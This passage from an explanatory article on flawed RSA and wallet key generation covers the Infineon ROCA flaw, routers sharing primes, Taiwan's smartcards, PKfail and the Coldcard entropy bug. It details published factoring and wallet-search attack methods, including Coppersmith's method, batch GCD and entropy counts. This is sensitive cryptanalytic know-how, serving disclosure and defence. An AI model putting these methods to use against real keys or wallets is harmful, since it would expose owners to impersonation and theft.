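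If the program in the miniature version starts from 11 instead of 1, multiplying by 17 gives 187, then 29, and so on through 12 remainders, none of which is in the list above. The 48 remainders fall into four such groups of 12. Infineon's method always starts in the same group, so it can produce only 12 of the 48 remainders, while a random start could produce any of them.

This one random choice preserves nearly all the entropy. Joye and Paillier calculated that their method loses less than 0.61 bits compared with a uniform choice of prime. A 256-bit prime has 246.2 bits of entropy out of a possible 246.8. Nemec and colleagues noticed the resemblance and concluded that the published method does not have the flaw.

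Bernstein and Lange guessed that Infineon had oversimplified something like Joye and Paillier's method. Joye and Paillier had published an earlier version with Serge Vaudenay in 2000, the year to which Infineon traces Fast Prime, so the dates would fit, but this doesn't prove a connection. Clavier and Coron's *On the Implementation of a Fast Prime Generation Algorithm* showed that even the safe method, if poorly implemented, can leak information through side channels, which are physical signals such as a chip's power use.

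### Recognising the keys

The pattern survives when the library multiplies the two primes. Apart from the product of the two remainders, every term in p × q is a multiple of M, so it disappears on division by M. That leaves

N mod M = 65537^(a+b) mod M

where b is the exponent for q. In the small example, 113,273 = 539 × 210 + 83, and 83 is 17³ mod 210. The exponent 3 is the sum of the exponents 1 and 2 in the two primes. Someone who has only the public key can divide it by 210, find 83 in the list of twelve and suspect that it came from this library. This is the key's fingerprint.

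With M = 210, a match is weak evidence, because 12 of the 48 possible remainders are on the list, so a quarter of keys from sound generators would match by chance. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance of an accidental match is about 2^62/2^216, or 2^−154, and it is smaller for longer keys. Nemec and colleagues found that the fingerprint matched all 3 million keys they tested from the Infineon library and none of the million from OpenSSL.

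A list of 2^62 remainders is too long to write out, so the test calculates whether some power of 65,537 leaves the same remainder as N. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which is hard enough in general that other encryption systems rely on it, but it is easy here. For 512-bit keys, the number of possible exponents is a product of small primes, none larger than 83. A computer can find the exponent's remainder for each of those factors and combine the answers, which takes an ordinary laptop microseconds.

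Owners can use the fingerprint to check whether their keys are weak, and the researchers released tools for this. An attacker can use the same test to sort through millions of public keys and spend computing time only on the weak ones.

### How half of a prime gives away the rest

The fingerprint gives the sum of the two exponents but not either exponent, so it doesn't reveal p or q. The attacker has to guess the exponent for p, which gives the remainder when p is divided by M, and then find k.

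Don Coppersmith's method, published in 1996, makes the second step possible. Someone who knows half the bits of p, which is a quarter of the length of N, can use it to calculate the rest quickly. The known part can be the first half of p or a remainder such as p mod M. If M has 300 bits, that remainder gives as much information as 300 bits of p.

This is obvious when M is larger than p, because the remainder is then p itself. According to Bernstein and Lange, Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1984 that M needs only a third as many bits as N, and later work based on Coppersmith's idea reduced this to a quarter.

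The method goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker knows M and has guessed the remainder r, so p = xM + r for some unknown and fairly small x.
2. The attacker doesn't know p but does know that it divides N. This is enough to write down several expressions that must be multiples of p² when x has the right value, such as N², N(xM + r) and (xM + r)².
3. Adding or subtracting multiples of these expressions gives more expressions with the same property. An algorithm called LLL looks for a combination whose coefficients are so small that its value at the right x must be less than p².
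4. The only multiple of p² that is smaller than p² is zero. The right x therefore makes the combination equal to zero, and standard software can solve that equation.

In practice the attack uses higher powers than p² and more expressions. If the guess for r is wrong, the answer doesn't divide N, and the attacker tries the next one.

### Getting the number of guesses down

Using this directly is infeasible, because the attacker would need about 2^255 guesses for a 2,048-bit key. But M has 971 bits for a key of that size, and Coppersmith's method needs only 512. The main idea in the attack is to trade the surplus information for fewer guesses.

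If p and some power of 65,537 leave the same remainder when divided by M, they also leave the same remainder when divided by any factor M′ of M. For a suitable smaller M′, the remainders of the powers repeat sooner, so there are fewer to try.

In the small example, "a quarter of the bits" means that M′ must be larger than the fourth root of 113,273, which is about 18.3. The best choice is M′ = 30. The powers of 17 leave only four remainders when divided by 30 (1, 17, 19 and 23), compared with twelve when divided by 210.

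The fingerprint halves the work again. N leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 30, as 17³ does, so the exponents of p and q must be either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2. In both cases one prime has exponent 2 or 3, and finding one prime is enough, so the attacker only has to try those two exponents. Exponent 2 means a prime of the form 30x + 19, and x = 16 gives 499, which divides 113,273. Trial and error is enough to find x when the numbers are this small, but in a real key x has hundreds of bits, and the attacker needs Coppersmith's method to calculate it.

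For 2,048-bit keys, the researchers chose an M′ of 552 bits, which cut the number of guesses from 2^255 to about 21 billion. For 1,024-bit keys, the number fell from 2^134 to about 550 million.

Some primes are much better to drop than others. For 512-bit keys, removing 167 from M loses 7.4 bits of knowledge but divides the number of guesses by 83. The attacker can't keep removing primes indefinitely, because each run of Coppersmith's method gets slower as M′ approaches the minimum. Nemec and colleagues therefore searched for the M′ that gave the lowest total time. They had to do this only once for each key length, because all keys of that length share the same M.

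### What it cost to break a key

In the worst case, factoring a key on one core of a 2014 Intel server processor would take just under 2 hours for a 512-bit key, 97 days for a 1,024-bit key and 141 years for a 2,048-bit key. The average time is half that. The guesses are independent, so an attacker can divide them among as many machines as they can afford. A thousand cores would finish the 141 years of work in 51 days.

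At Amazon's prices at the time, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76, and breaking a 2,048-bit key at most $40,305. An attacker who already owned the computers and had many keys to break would pay about $944 in electricity for each 2,048-bit key. That is too expensive for reading a stranger's email, but it would be worth paying to forge a valuable contract or take over popular software.

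The researchers got the figures for the shorter keys by breaking real keys picked at random. They extrapolated the 2,048-bit figure, since breaking a single random key could have taken over a century of processor time. At that length, they instead generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, exported the private keys and used them to select the 24 that their program would break soonest. It broke each within a week. The extrapolation is fairly safe because the program does the same computation for every guess. At 0.212 seconds each, 21 billion guesses take about 141 years.

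Bernstein and Lange's work also supports the estimate. The researchers had announced the flaw on 16 October 2017 but held back the method for two weeks so that people could replace their keys. Bernstein and Lange tried to rebuild it from public information. The detection tool's code contained the lists of allowed remainders, and the title of the unpublished paper mentioned Coppersmith. They had the main ideas within a day. Within a week, working part time, they had a program for 2,048-bit keys that ran 5–25% faster than the original.

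They concluded that the announcement had already revealed the critical information. They also pointed out that the 2016 study had published much the same clue, and their "best guess" was that serious attackers had been quietly exploiting the flaw for years. This is possible, but the speed of their reconstruction is weak evidence for it, because they knew that a practical attack existed and roughly what kind it was. Švenda and colleagues had studied the same unusual remainders in 2016 without that knowledge and thought them harmless.

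### Why a longer key could be weaker

Longer RSA keys are ordinarily harder to factor. Infineon's keys broke this rule because M stayed the same over a wide range of key lengths and then jumped.

The attacker needs to know a quarter as many bits as N has. Any bits of M beyond that are surplus, which the attacker can trade for fewer guesses:

| Key length (bits) | Bits in M | Bits needed | Surplus | Worst case on one core |
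|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 219 | 128 | 91 | 1.9 hours |
| 1,024 | 475 | 256 | 219 | 97 days |
| 1,952 | 475 | 488 | none | method doesn't work |
| 2,048 | 971 | 512 | 459 | 141 years |
| 3,072 | 971 | 768 | 203 | 2.8 × 10^25 years |
| 3,936 | 971 | 984 | none | method doesn't work |
| 4,096 | 1,962 | 1,024 | 938 | 1.3 × 10^9 years |

Keys of 2,048 and 3,072 bits use the same M, but attacking the longer key requires more of it, so the attacker can discard less of M to reduce the number of guesses. At 3,936 bits, M is slightly too small for the method to work. At 3,968 bits, the library switches to a much larger M, which makes a 4,096-bit key easier to break than a 3,072-bit one, although neither is practical to break. Likewise, a 1,280-bit key is harder to break than a 2,048-bit key.

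The practical attacks therefore work on three ranges of key length. *ROCA*, the public notice about the flaw by Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), lists them as 512 to 704 bits, 992 to 1,216 bits and 1,984 to 2,144 bits. Each range begins at or just after the length at which a new M comes into use. The two most common key lengths, 1,024 and 2,048 bits, are both near the bottom of a range.

Nemec and colleagues therefore recommended 3,072-bit keys for anyone who had to keep using an affected chip, or 1,952-bit keys if the chip could go no higher than 2,048. This was only a last resort, since those keys have the same pattern and someone might improve the attack. It was safer to generate the key with other software and copy it onto the chip, because the flaw affected only how the chip made keys, not how it used them. For the longer term, they suggested having two or more independent implementations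 generate each key together.

### How many keys and devices were affected

The researchers looked for the fingerprint wherever they could get hold of public keys or of devices to test:

| Source of the keys | Sample | Fingerprint found | Of a breakable length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 (54.87%) | all |
| Estonian e-residents | 4,414 people | 4,414 (100%) | all |
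| Laptops with a TPM | 41 models | 10 (24%) | all |
| PGP email keys | 9 million | 2,892 | 956 |
| GitHub login keys | 4.7 million | 447 | 237 |
| Websites | over 100 million certificates | 15 | 15 |

Estonia's numbers are the most striking because its citizens use their cards to sign legal documents and deal with the government online, and because it ran a public directory of their keys. The researchers took a random sample, so their estimate of the share of affected cards is good. The e-residents are foreigners whom Estonia gives a digital identity. A separate sample of 30,471 Estonians who used a mobile phone for the same purposes contained no weak keys. Estonia blocked the affected keys from 3 November 2017.

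A TPM is a chip that holds a computer's most sensitive keys, including those that protect an encrypted disk. Every Infineon TPM that the researchers found in a laptop model from 2013 or later produced weak keys. They concluded that someone who stole such a laptop could factor one of the chip's keys and decrypt the disk in some common set-ups, though they didn't test this. They also warned of the damage that could follow if someone factored a TPM's endorsement key, the permanent key that proves the chip is genuine. Infineon replied that it makes those keys in the factory with the slower method. The researchers did not describe a weak endorsement key, and Infineon is in a better position to know how the keys are made.

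Most of the PGP keys probably came from the YubiKey 4, a small security device that plugs into a computer. Keys with the fingerprint became common in July 2015, around the time it went on sale, and 436 of them included the device's name in the owner's details. Its maker had recommended generating keys on a computer and copying them to the device, which would have avoided the problem, but many users evidently didn't. About two thirds of the PGP keys were too long for the attack.

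Few keys on GitHub were affected, but the possible damage was still significant. Some of the keys belonged to programmers in organisations whose projects had more than 50,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, and other developers build such code into their own products.

Nearly all of the 15 web keys belonged to sites connected with industrial control systems. Most of the keys had leading digits outside the range that Infineon's chips produce, which suggests that a different program used the same formula. The researchers found no weak keys among the certificate authorities that browsers trust, where a single broken key would have let an attacker impersonate any website. None of the 13 bank cards they tested had a weak key, although six had Infineon chips.

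The flaw looks very common in some rows and negligible in others because the large public collections, such as website certificates, contain mostly keys from ordinary software like OpenSSL. The flaw was most common in smartcards and TPMs. Keys from these devices rarely appear in any public list, so they were also the hardest to search for.

Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. They didn't publish a calculation, but there are good reasons to believe the estimate. Infineon was one of the three largest makers of security chips, the faulty code had been in use since 2012 at the latest, and a quarter of the 41 laptop models they tested had the problem. *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue*, by the YubiKey maker Yubico, put the number of affected computers alone in the "millions". The laptop sample is the weakest evidence because it was small and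 the researchers didn't weight it by sales.

The number of confirmed weak keys is much smaller. The study's samples add up to about 79,000. The public notice gave a figure of about 760,000, which probably includes all of Estonia's affected cards, since Bernstein and Lange mention 750,000 of them. According to the notice, the true total might be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

A device with the faulty library also doesn't necessarily hold a weak key. Its developers may have chosen the slower method, or its owner may have copied in a key generated elsewhere. Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* described generating keys on the card as "seldom used, but important". Infineon had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, but the bank cards are consistent with its description. So "tens of millions" is best read as the number of devices that could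 produce weak keys. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many did.

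## Devices that generated keys sharing a prime factor

Many routers, firewalls and other small network devices generated their RSA keys soon after starting up for the first time, before they had gathered enough entropy, and thousands of them produced the same prime. Their method for making keys was reasonable but had almost no random input, whereas Infineon's chips used good random numbers in a flawed formula.

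### A router's first minute

A router usually has a web page where its owner can change the settings, and it needs a key to encrypt connections to that page. Most owners never create a key, so the device generates its own the first time it runs. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) worked out how this key generation failed on Linux, which many such devices use.

Linux keeps its entropy in several pools. The input pool collects the timing of unpredictable events, such as key presses and disk reads. A separate pool supplies `/dev/urandom`, the source that every program in the study read when it needed random bytes for a key. On a small device the sequence was:

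1. The device starts with predictable pools. Its memory has lost whatever it held before, and if it has no working clock, every unit starts at the same "time".
2. Linux begins adding event timings to the input pool. With no keyboard and often no disk, the device has few events to time.
3. Linux passes nothing from the input pool to the urandom pool until it estimates that the input pool holds 192 bits of entropy.
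4. The web or SSH server starts, finds that it has no key, and reads 32 bytes from urandom to make one. Urandom never makes a program wait, so it supplies the bytes anyway.
5. The input pool reaches 192 bits, too late to help the key.

On an ordinary Ubuntu server, the last step came 66 seconds after start-up, well after the SSH server had read its bytes. The researchers then made a desktop PC behave like a cheap device by clearing the pools, fixing the clock and limiting the processor to one thread. They started it 1,000 times, and urandom produced the same stream of bytes every time. Only the point where the SSH server began reading varied, because other programs had sometimes read more of the stream first. The server got 27 different results, and the most common came up in 23.7% of the starts.

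### The same first prime and a different second one

Two devices that start with the same seed should generate the same key. Each owner could then decrypt the other's traffic, but a stranger with only the public key still couldn't factor it. OpenSSL made matters worse by mixing the current time in seconds into its entropy pool each time its RSA code requested a random number, which it did dozens or hundreds of times per key.

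Suppose two routers start generating a key with identical pools and identical clocks. What happens next depends on when the clock moves to the next second:

- If it doesn't move before both primes are finished, the routers get identical keys.
- If it moves while they are looking for p, they usually get different values of both p and q.
- If it moves while they are looking for q, they already have the same p. One router may be slightly faster than the other, so the new time enters their pools at different points and they find different values of q.

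Heninger and colleagues tested this by generating 14 million keys with a modified copy of OpenSSL. Keys with a shared prime appeared when the program started shortly before the clock changed. The change added entropy halfway through key generation, so keys that would have been identical shared only one prime, which let anyone factor them. The window of starting times that produced such keys was longer on slower simulated machines, and on very slow ones it covered nearly every starting time.

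Only 23% of the keys that the team factored had a property typical of OpenSSL's primes, so software other than OpenSSL must have failed in a similar way.

### Factoring both keys at once

Suppose two routers publish the moduli N₁ = 10,403 and N₂ = 10,807. An attacker who suspects that they share a prime looks for their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method finds it by repeated division, without factoring either number:

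10,807 = 1 × 10,403 + 404

10,403 = 25 × 404 + 303

404 = 1 × 303 + 101

303 = 3 × 101

The last nonzero remainder is 101, so that is the shared prime. Dividing each modulus by 101 gives 10,403 = 101 × 103 and 10,807 = 101 × 107, and from these factors the attacker can compute both private keys.

By 2012, nobody had publicly factored a properly generated 1,024-bit modulus, but an ordinary computer could find the greatest common divisor of two moduli of that size in about 15 microseconds.

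Neither key looks weak on its own, and an attacker who had only one of the two would have to factor it directly or reproduce the state of the router that made it. A key's safety therefore depends on keys that belong to strangers. *Public Keys*, a 2012 study by Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues, points out that a new key can expose a previously safe old one. Destroying the new key doesn't help if someone has already copied its public half.

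The number of device pairs that share a prime grows with the square of the number of devices tested. Suppose a type of device has 32 bits of entropy when it chooses its first prime, which is Lenstra and colleagues' admittedly rough guess for some of the devices they found. Among 10,000 such devices, the chance that any two share that prime is only about 1%, but among a million, there should be more than 100 matching pairs. A manufacturer who tests a few hundred units will therefore probably see nothing wrong.

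### Comparing millions of keys

Heninger and colleagues had about 11 million different moduli, which make 6 × 10^13 pairs. Checking every pair would have taken about 30 years at 15 microseconds each. They instead used a much faster method from the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that compares each modulus with the product of all the others.

Adding two sound keys, N₃ = 12,317 (109 × 113) and N₄ = 16,637 (127 × 131), to the example shows how it works.

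1. Multiply the moduli in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. Here N₁N₂ = 112,425,221 and N₃N₄ = 204,917,929, and their product P is about 2.3 × 10^16. This is the product tree.
2. Work back down the tree. Find the remainder of P on division by (N₁N₂)², then divide that by N₁² and keep the remainder, which is 89,309,755. Do the same for the other moduli.
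3. Divide each final remainder by its own modulus. For N₁ this gives 8,585, which is what the product of the other three keys leaves on division by N₁.
4. Find the greatest common divisor of that number and the modulus. For 8,585 and 10,403 it is 101. For N₃ and N₄ it is 1, so they share no prime with any other key.

The squares are necessary because P is a multiple of N₁, so dividing P by N₁ would always leave a remainder of zero. The tree saves time because the numbers shrink at every step down, and the computer handles the enormous product only a few times instead of once per key.

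The whole computation took 5.5 hours on one processor core, or 1.3 hours on a rented 16-core machine at a cost of about $5. Anyone who had collected the public keys could have done the same for that price.

### The two surveys of 2012

Two groups made this comparison independently and published their results in 2012. Heninger and colleagues scanned the whole public internet, collected keys from 12.8 million web-type servers and 10.2 million SSH servers, and combined them with an earlier public collection. They factored 16,717 of the 11.2 million different RSA moduli, or 0.15%. Because several devices often used the same key, the factored moduli gave them the private keys of 64,081 web-type servers, or 0.50% of those scanned.

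Lenstra and colleagues factored 12,934 (0.2%) of 6.4 million different moduli from existing collections of certificates and email-encryption keys. A single prime appeared in 4,627 of the factored moduli.

The groups agreed on the basic finding but differed in how well they could explain it. Lenstra and colleagues suspected poor seeding but couldn't account for the patterns. They found a wide variety of names on the affected certificates, declined to reveal which users or devices were involved, and said their data gave more reason for concern than the other group had reported. They were most puzzled by a set of nine primes that had produced 36 moduli, one for every possible pair, which they thought must come from very poor seeding or "intentional malfeasance".

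Heninger and colleagues had almost certainly found the same nine primes, and they traced them to IBM cards for managing servers remotely. The cards could produce only those 36 keys, which a later study attributed to a bug in the code that generated the primes. In nearly every other case, the keys that shared a prime also came from a single manufacturer. The largest group was a line of Juniper firewalls. The team found 46,993 of these firewalls and factored the keys of 12,688. Of those factored keys, 7,510 shared one prime.

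Their explanation is much better supported, because they identified the devices and reproduced the fault. It also suggests that the flaw was less dangerous to ordinary web users. Browser-trusted authorities had signed only two of the certificates with factored keys, and both certificates had expired. The flaw mostly put the devices' owners at risk, since an attacker who intercepted a connection to a firewall's settings page could learn the administrator's password.

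The groups also drew different conclusions about RSA. Lenstra and colleagues found little sharing among DSA keys and considered RSA the greater worry, but they had examined only keys, not signatures. Heninger and colleagues checked signatures from SSH servers and found repeated nonces, which exposed the DSA private keys of 105,728 servers, over 40 times the number of SSH servers whose RSA keys they could factor. Some small devices seeded their SSH software once at start-up and added no more randomness afterward. In one test, two machines at different addresses produced the same sequence of nonces and still matched an hour later.

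### Whether the problem has gone away

Linux's developers released changes to the random number generator in July 2012, and in 2014 they added a way to request random bytes that makes a program wait until the generator has a proper seed.

Hastings, Fried and Heninger (2016), in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, tracked the problem through six years of internet scans. They factored 313,330 of 81.2 million moduli, or 0.39%. The number of vulnerable devices online rose after 2012, but this total doesn't show by how much, because it includes keys from devices that had gone offline by 2016.

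The original team warned 37 manufacturers about weak RSA keys, and five published a security advisory. Juniper was one of the five, but the number of its vulnerable firewalls rose for two more years. Hastings and colleagues found that about 1,100 internet addresses switched from a weak Juniper key to a sound one, while 1,200 switched from a sound key to a weak one. The number of vulnerable firewalls fell most in April 2014, when Heartbleed, a different flaw in OpenSSL, became public and thousands of the firewalls disappeared from the scans. Meanwhile, Huawei, D-Link and others had begun selling new products with the same flaw as the older devices.

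Later surveys found very different rates of weak keys, mainly because they sampled different things. In *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* (2019), Kilgallin and Vasko could break 1 in 172 of the certificates they had collected by scanning the internet, but only five of 100 million from the public logs where certificate authorities record what they issue. In *Factoring RSA Keys Found in Certificate Transparency Logs*, Raddum and Våge broke eight of 159 million keys from a 2021 log, all in certificates from one authority, ZeroSSL. A search of ZeroSSL's certificates found 355 weak keys, which the company blamed on a single customer who had generated keys in an automated browser.

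*The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*, a report by Allshouse for the security company Bitsight with data up to 2021, probably describes the last large scan that covered devices well. Allshouse also sampled 10 million keys from each year since 2015 and found that the number sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 to about 1,200. Most of the remaining weak keys came from products that earlier studies had named, and many of their certificates had expired. In *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) compared the login keys that programmers publish on code-hosting sites. They found 56 otherwise sound keys that shared a prime in June 2023 and none in January 2025.

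| Survey | Data from | Sample | Broken through a shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenstra and colleagues | to 2011 | 6.4 million keys | 12,934 (0.2%) |
| Heninger and colleagues | 2010–2012 | 11.2 million keys | 16,717 (0.15%) |
| Hastings and colleagues | 2010–2016 | 81.2 million keys | 313,330 (0.39%) |
| Kilgallin and Vasko | 2015–2019 | 75 million certificates | 435,000 (0.58%) |
| Allshouse | 2021 | 86 million keys | 13,652 (0.016%) |
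| Lenski | 2024 | 11.5 million keys | none, apart from Debian's |
| Bäumer and colleagues | January 2025 | 10.4 million login keys | none |

The problem has clearly shrunk, but the two zeros at the bottom don't prove that it is gone. Lenski's keys came largely from certificate logs and programmers' accounts, where weak keys were always rare. A larger study, *DROIDCCT* (2026), examined 505 million RSA keys from Android devices and found 94 weak ones. Some were corrupted, and the rest were factored by tests for signs of low entropy in a key's primes. The factored keys came from devices with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware.

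Scans also miss any device behind a company's firewall. *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates*, a 2023 paper by Cisco researchers Chi, Enright and McGrew, covered 226 million certificates, most of which Cisco had issued for its own products. The researchers found shared primes or duplicate keys in dozens of models, including an office telephone that was still on sale. The older models alone accounted for more than 4 million devices.

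They advise engineers to test the first key from each of many devices. A single device that generates thousands of keys in a row gathers entropy as it runs, so its keys look fine despite the fault. Repeats among the first keys also give a rough estimate of how many different keys the generator can make. If 100 devices produce only 95 different keys, the best estimate is about 957, which is less than 10 bits of entropy.

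### Taiwan's smartcards

Routers lack a good source of randomness, but Taiwan's Citizen Digital Certificate cards, which people use to identify themselves to government services online, had a built-in hardware random number generator and a security certification. For *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded more than 2 million of the cards' 1,024-bit public keys and factored 184 of them.

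A search for common divisors broke the first 103 keys. The shared primes were visibly not random. The most common, which appeared in 46 keys, was the first prime after 2^511 + 2^510, which in binary is two ones followed by a long run of zeros and a few final digits. Other primes consisted mostly of a short repeated pattern. Apparently, the hardware random number generator on some cards had got stuck, and the cards had used the next prime after its output.

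The researchers guessed that other cards had produced primes that were close to these patterns but appeared in only one key. They tried the likely patterns as the known part of a prime and used Coppersmith's method to calculate the rest, which broke another 81 keys. A search for common divisors would not have found these keys, so counting the keys that share primes gives only a minimum for the number of weak keys.

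The failure rate among Taiwan's cards was less than 1 in 10,000, and most apparently worked properly, so a tester with a few dozen cards would almost certainly have passed them all. Amiet and Romailler (2018), who collected 327 million RSA keys, confirmed an earlier finding that another smartcard model had a bad random number generator and made keys with common factors.

### When every device has the same key

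In the extreme case, devices don't generate their own keys because the manufacturer puts the same key pair into every unit. An attacker can buy one unit, extract the private key and use it against all the others. In 2012, Heninger and colleagues found manufacturers' default keys or certificates on at least 5.23% of web-type servers, ten times the share with keys that could be factored because of shared primes. The same certificate appeared on 90,779 home routers of one model.

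The greatest common divisor of two identical moduli is the modulus itself, so computing it reveals neither prime. Researchers find these keys by looking for duplicates, but they then have to work out which duplicates are deliberate, since a company may choose to use one key on many of its own servers.

PKfail, which the security firm Binarly disclosed in July 2024, affected Secure Boot, a feature that stops a computer from running start-up software without an approved signature. Secure Boot's top-level key is the platform key, and whoever holds its private half can change the list of approved signers. Each computer maker is supposed to generate its own platform key. American Megatrends, which supplies start-up code to many of them, included a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST", and several manufacturers sold computers with it still in place.

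Those computers contained only the public half, so taking one apart wouldn't have revealed the private half. But in 2022 someone posted the private half of one test key on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. Binarly found that more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro relied on that key. Anyone with the file and administrator access to one of those computers could make it accept malicious start-up software as genuine.

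## Wallet software and devices that used the wrong random number generator

In several cases since 2020, wallet software has generated its secrets with a kind of random number generator that programmers normally use for games and simulations. The resulting thefts are much easier to count than the harm from the weak Debian keys or the routers' shared primes, because a public ledger records when the cryptocurrency was moved. Nobody knows how much harm those earlier flaws did, since an attacker who works out a private key can usually use it without leaving a trace.

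### Why one search finds every weak wallet

Bitcoin and similar currencies record every payment and the address that received it on a public ledger called the blockchain. An address is a short code that software computes from a public key. Whoever has the matching private key can spend the money at that address, and no bank can reverse the payment.

One wallet may use hundreds of addresses, so most wallets derive all their private keys from a single recovery phrase of 12 or 24 words. The software draws random bits and translates them into words from a standard list of 2,048, so each word encodes 11 bits. Twelve words hold 132 bits, made up of 128 random bits and a four-bit checksum for catching copying mistakes. Twenty-four words hold 256 random bits plus a checksum. Every later step is public and deterministic, so a faulty generator limited to a billion phrases can produce only a billion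 wallets.

A thief who can list those phrases can test every wallet the faulty generator ever made in one pass through the list. Each phrase leads to certain addresses, and the blockchain shows whether they hold any money. The search takes about the same amount of work whether there are ten such wallets or ten million, and the thief doesn't need to choose a victim or have access to the owner's device. An attacker with the list of Debian keys, by contrast, still had to contact each server and find something on it worth stealing.

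Researchers can use the same scan to count the wallets at risk and the money in them. Nobody could do this for Infineon's chips, because most of their public keys don't appear in any public list.

### How Coldcard stopped using its hardware generator

The Canadian company Coinkite makes Coldcard, a small device that stores bitcoin keys offline. Early models made recovery phrases using the hardware random number generator in the main chip. According to Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026), an attempt to improve the device's cryptography ended this practice in March 2021.

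Coinkite replaced its own code for elliptic-curve calculations with libsecp256k1, the library that Bitcoin's main software uses, as the usual advice against home-made cryptography recommends. Coldcard runs MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language for small chips, so Coinkite also needed a library called libngu to connect MicroPython to libsecp256k1. Libngu also supplied random numbers, and Coinkite changed the wallet-generation code, which had read the hardware generator directly, to use libngu instead.

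Libngu gets its randomness from a function named `rng_get`. MicroPython contains two versions of this function, and the `MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG` setting determines which one goes into the device's software. If the setting is 1, `rng_get` reads the chip's hardware generator, and if it is 0, `rng_get` runs Yasmarang, a small general-purpose pseudorandom generator that offers no protection against someone trying to predict its output.

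Coinkite had set the setting's value to 0. The company had written its own code for reading the hardware generator and didn't need MicroPython's. A comment above the setting reads, "We have our own version of this code." Coinkite believed that 0 would leave out both versions of `rng_get`, but that value selected the software one.

The mistake did not affect recovery phrases until the new library, libngu, was introduced. Coinkite's hardware code used different function names, so the build tools connected libngu to the only available function called `rng_get`, which was MicroPython's Yasmarang version. That version takes the same inputs and returns the same type of output as the hardware version, so the tools reported no error.

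Libngu did include a check meant to guarantee a hardware generator. It stops the build with an error message under this condition:

`#ifndef MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG`

The instruction `#ifndef` ("if not defined") tests whether the setting exists and ignores its value. Coinkite had defined the setting as 0, so the build went ahead. A check that the value wasn't 0 would have stopped the build.

The hardware generator kept working, but the device used it only for less important tasks. Most of the randomness came from what Coinkite's developer called "a PRNG that I didn't know was actually in the source code base". Two functions had the same name, and the build tools selected the wrong one. The error resembles Debian's, where two identical lines of code did very different jobs.

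Engineers at the payments company Block, who investigated the flaw separately, point out in *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware* that it affected other secrets besides recovery phrases. Libngu also generated the private keys for paper wallets (single keys that owners print out), passwords for the device's notes feature and temporary keys for encrypting backups as they moved between devices.

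### Forty bits, 72 bits or fewer

On a Coldcard, Yasmarang's starting value came from the chip's identification number and timer readings. The identification number never changes and isn't secret. The timer readings vary, but anyone who knows roughly how the device starts up can rule out many of them.

Coinkite's preliminary estimates are about 40 bits of effective entropy for the older models, the Mk2 and Mk3, and about 72 bits for the newer Mk4, Mk5 and Q. The design called for 128 bits.

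Block arrived at similar totals but interpreted them very differently. For the older models, it multiplied the 80,000 possible values of a fast timer by the 86,400 seconds in a day and the 256 fractions of a second that the clock can show, which gives about 1.8 trillion combinations, or 2^40.7. Block treats this as a loose upper limit, because the total would be reached only if all three readings varied independently. The older models' start-up code switches off the oscillator that drives the clock, so the clock readings may well be the same every time. In that case, an attacker who knew the chip's identification number would have only the 80,000 timer values to try.

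Even without the identification number, the search might be small. The firmware combines part of that number with the fast timer into a single 32-bit value. If the clock readings are constant, every older Coldcard started from one of at most 4.3 billion values, and a thief could cover them all in one search. The thief would also have to test each starting value with every plausible count of random numbers the device had drawn before it made the phrase.

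The newer models have two secure elements, separate chips that guard the device's secrets, and Coinkite used them as an extra source of randomness. At start-up, the firmware collects 40 bytes from the two chips and hashes them. But Block found that it keeps only four bytes (32 bits) of the hash and uses them to replace one number inside libngu's own small generator. The secure elements can therefore add at most 32 bits of randomness.

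The wallet hashes the generator's output again before turning it into words, which makes the phrases look more random but can't increase their number.

The table gives Block's counts for an attacker who knows the identification number and the history of earlier draws. The times assume a million guesses a second.

| Models | What the attacker must guess | Possible phrases | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
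| Mk2, Mk3 | nothing | 1 | immediate |
| Mk2, Mk3 | fast timer | 80,000 | 0.08 seconds |
| Mk2, Mk3 | fast timer and clock | up to 2^40.7 | 20 days |
| Mk4, Mk5, Q | 32 bits from the secure elements | up to 2^32 | 72 minutes |
| Mk4, Mk5, Q | those 32 bits, fast timer and clock | up to 2^73.3 | 360 million years |

Coinkite's figure of 72 bits and Block's of 73.3 are almost the same, but the two companies disagree about whether an owner can rely on it. Coinkite presents its figure as the effective size of the search, while Block writes of its own, "This is not 73-bit cryptographic security." At most 32 of those 73 bits come from a source designed to be unpredictable, and the other 41 depend on timers.

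If the clock readings turned out to be constant on the newer models too, and the identification number were known, there would be about 2^49 possibilities (120,000 values of their slightly faster timer times 2^32). A thousand machines, each making a million guesses a second, could try them all in six days.

Block's reading is the safer one. The 32-bit limit follows directly from the published code, but the rest depends on how the timers behave, which Block had not fully tested on real devices. Both companies tell owners of the newer models to replace their phrases.

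Coinkite and Block also differ on when the problem began. Coinkite lists version 4.0.1 as the first affected firmware for the older models. Block traced the change to a line of code from 1 March 2021 and found it in version 4.0.0, released on 17 March. Anyone who made a wallet with 4.0.0 would be safer following Block's list. Coinkite also says that both secure elements supplied values from hardware generators, but Block found that the code reads the second chip's contribution from a page of stored data. That doesn't change the total, because the firmware keeps only 32 bits either way.

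### What thieves took from Coldcard owners

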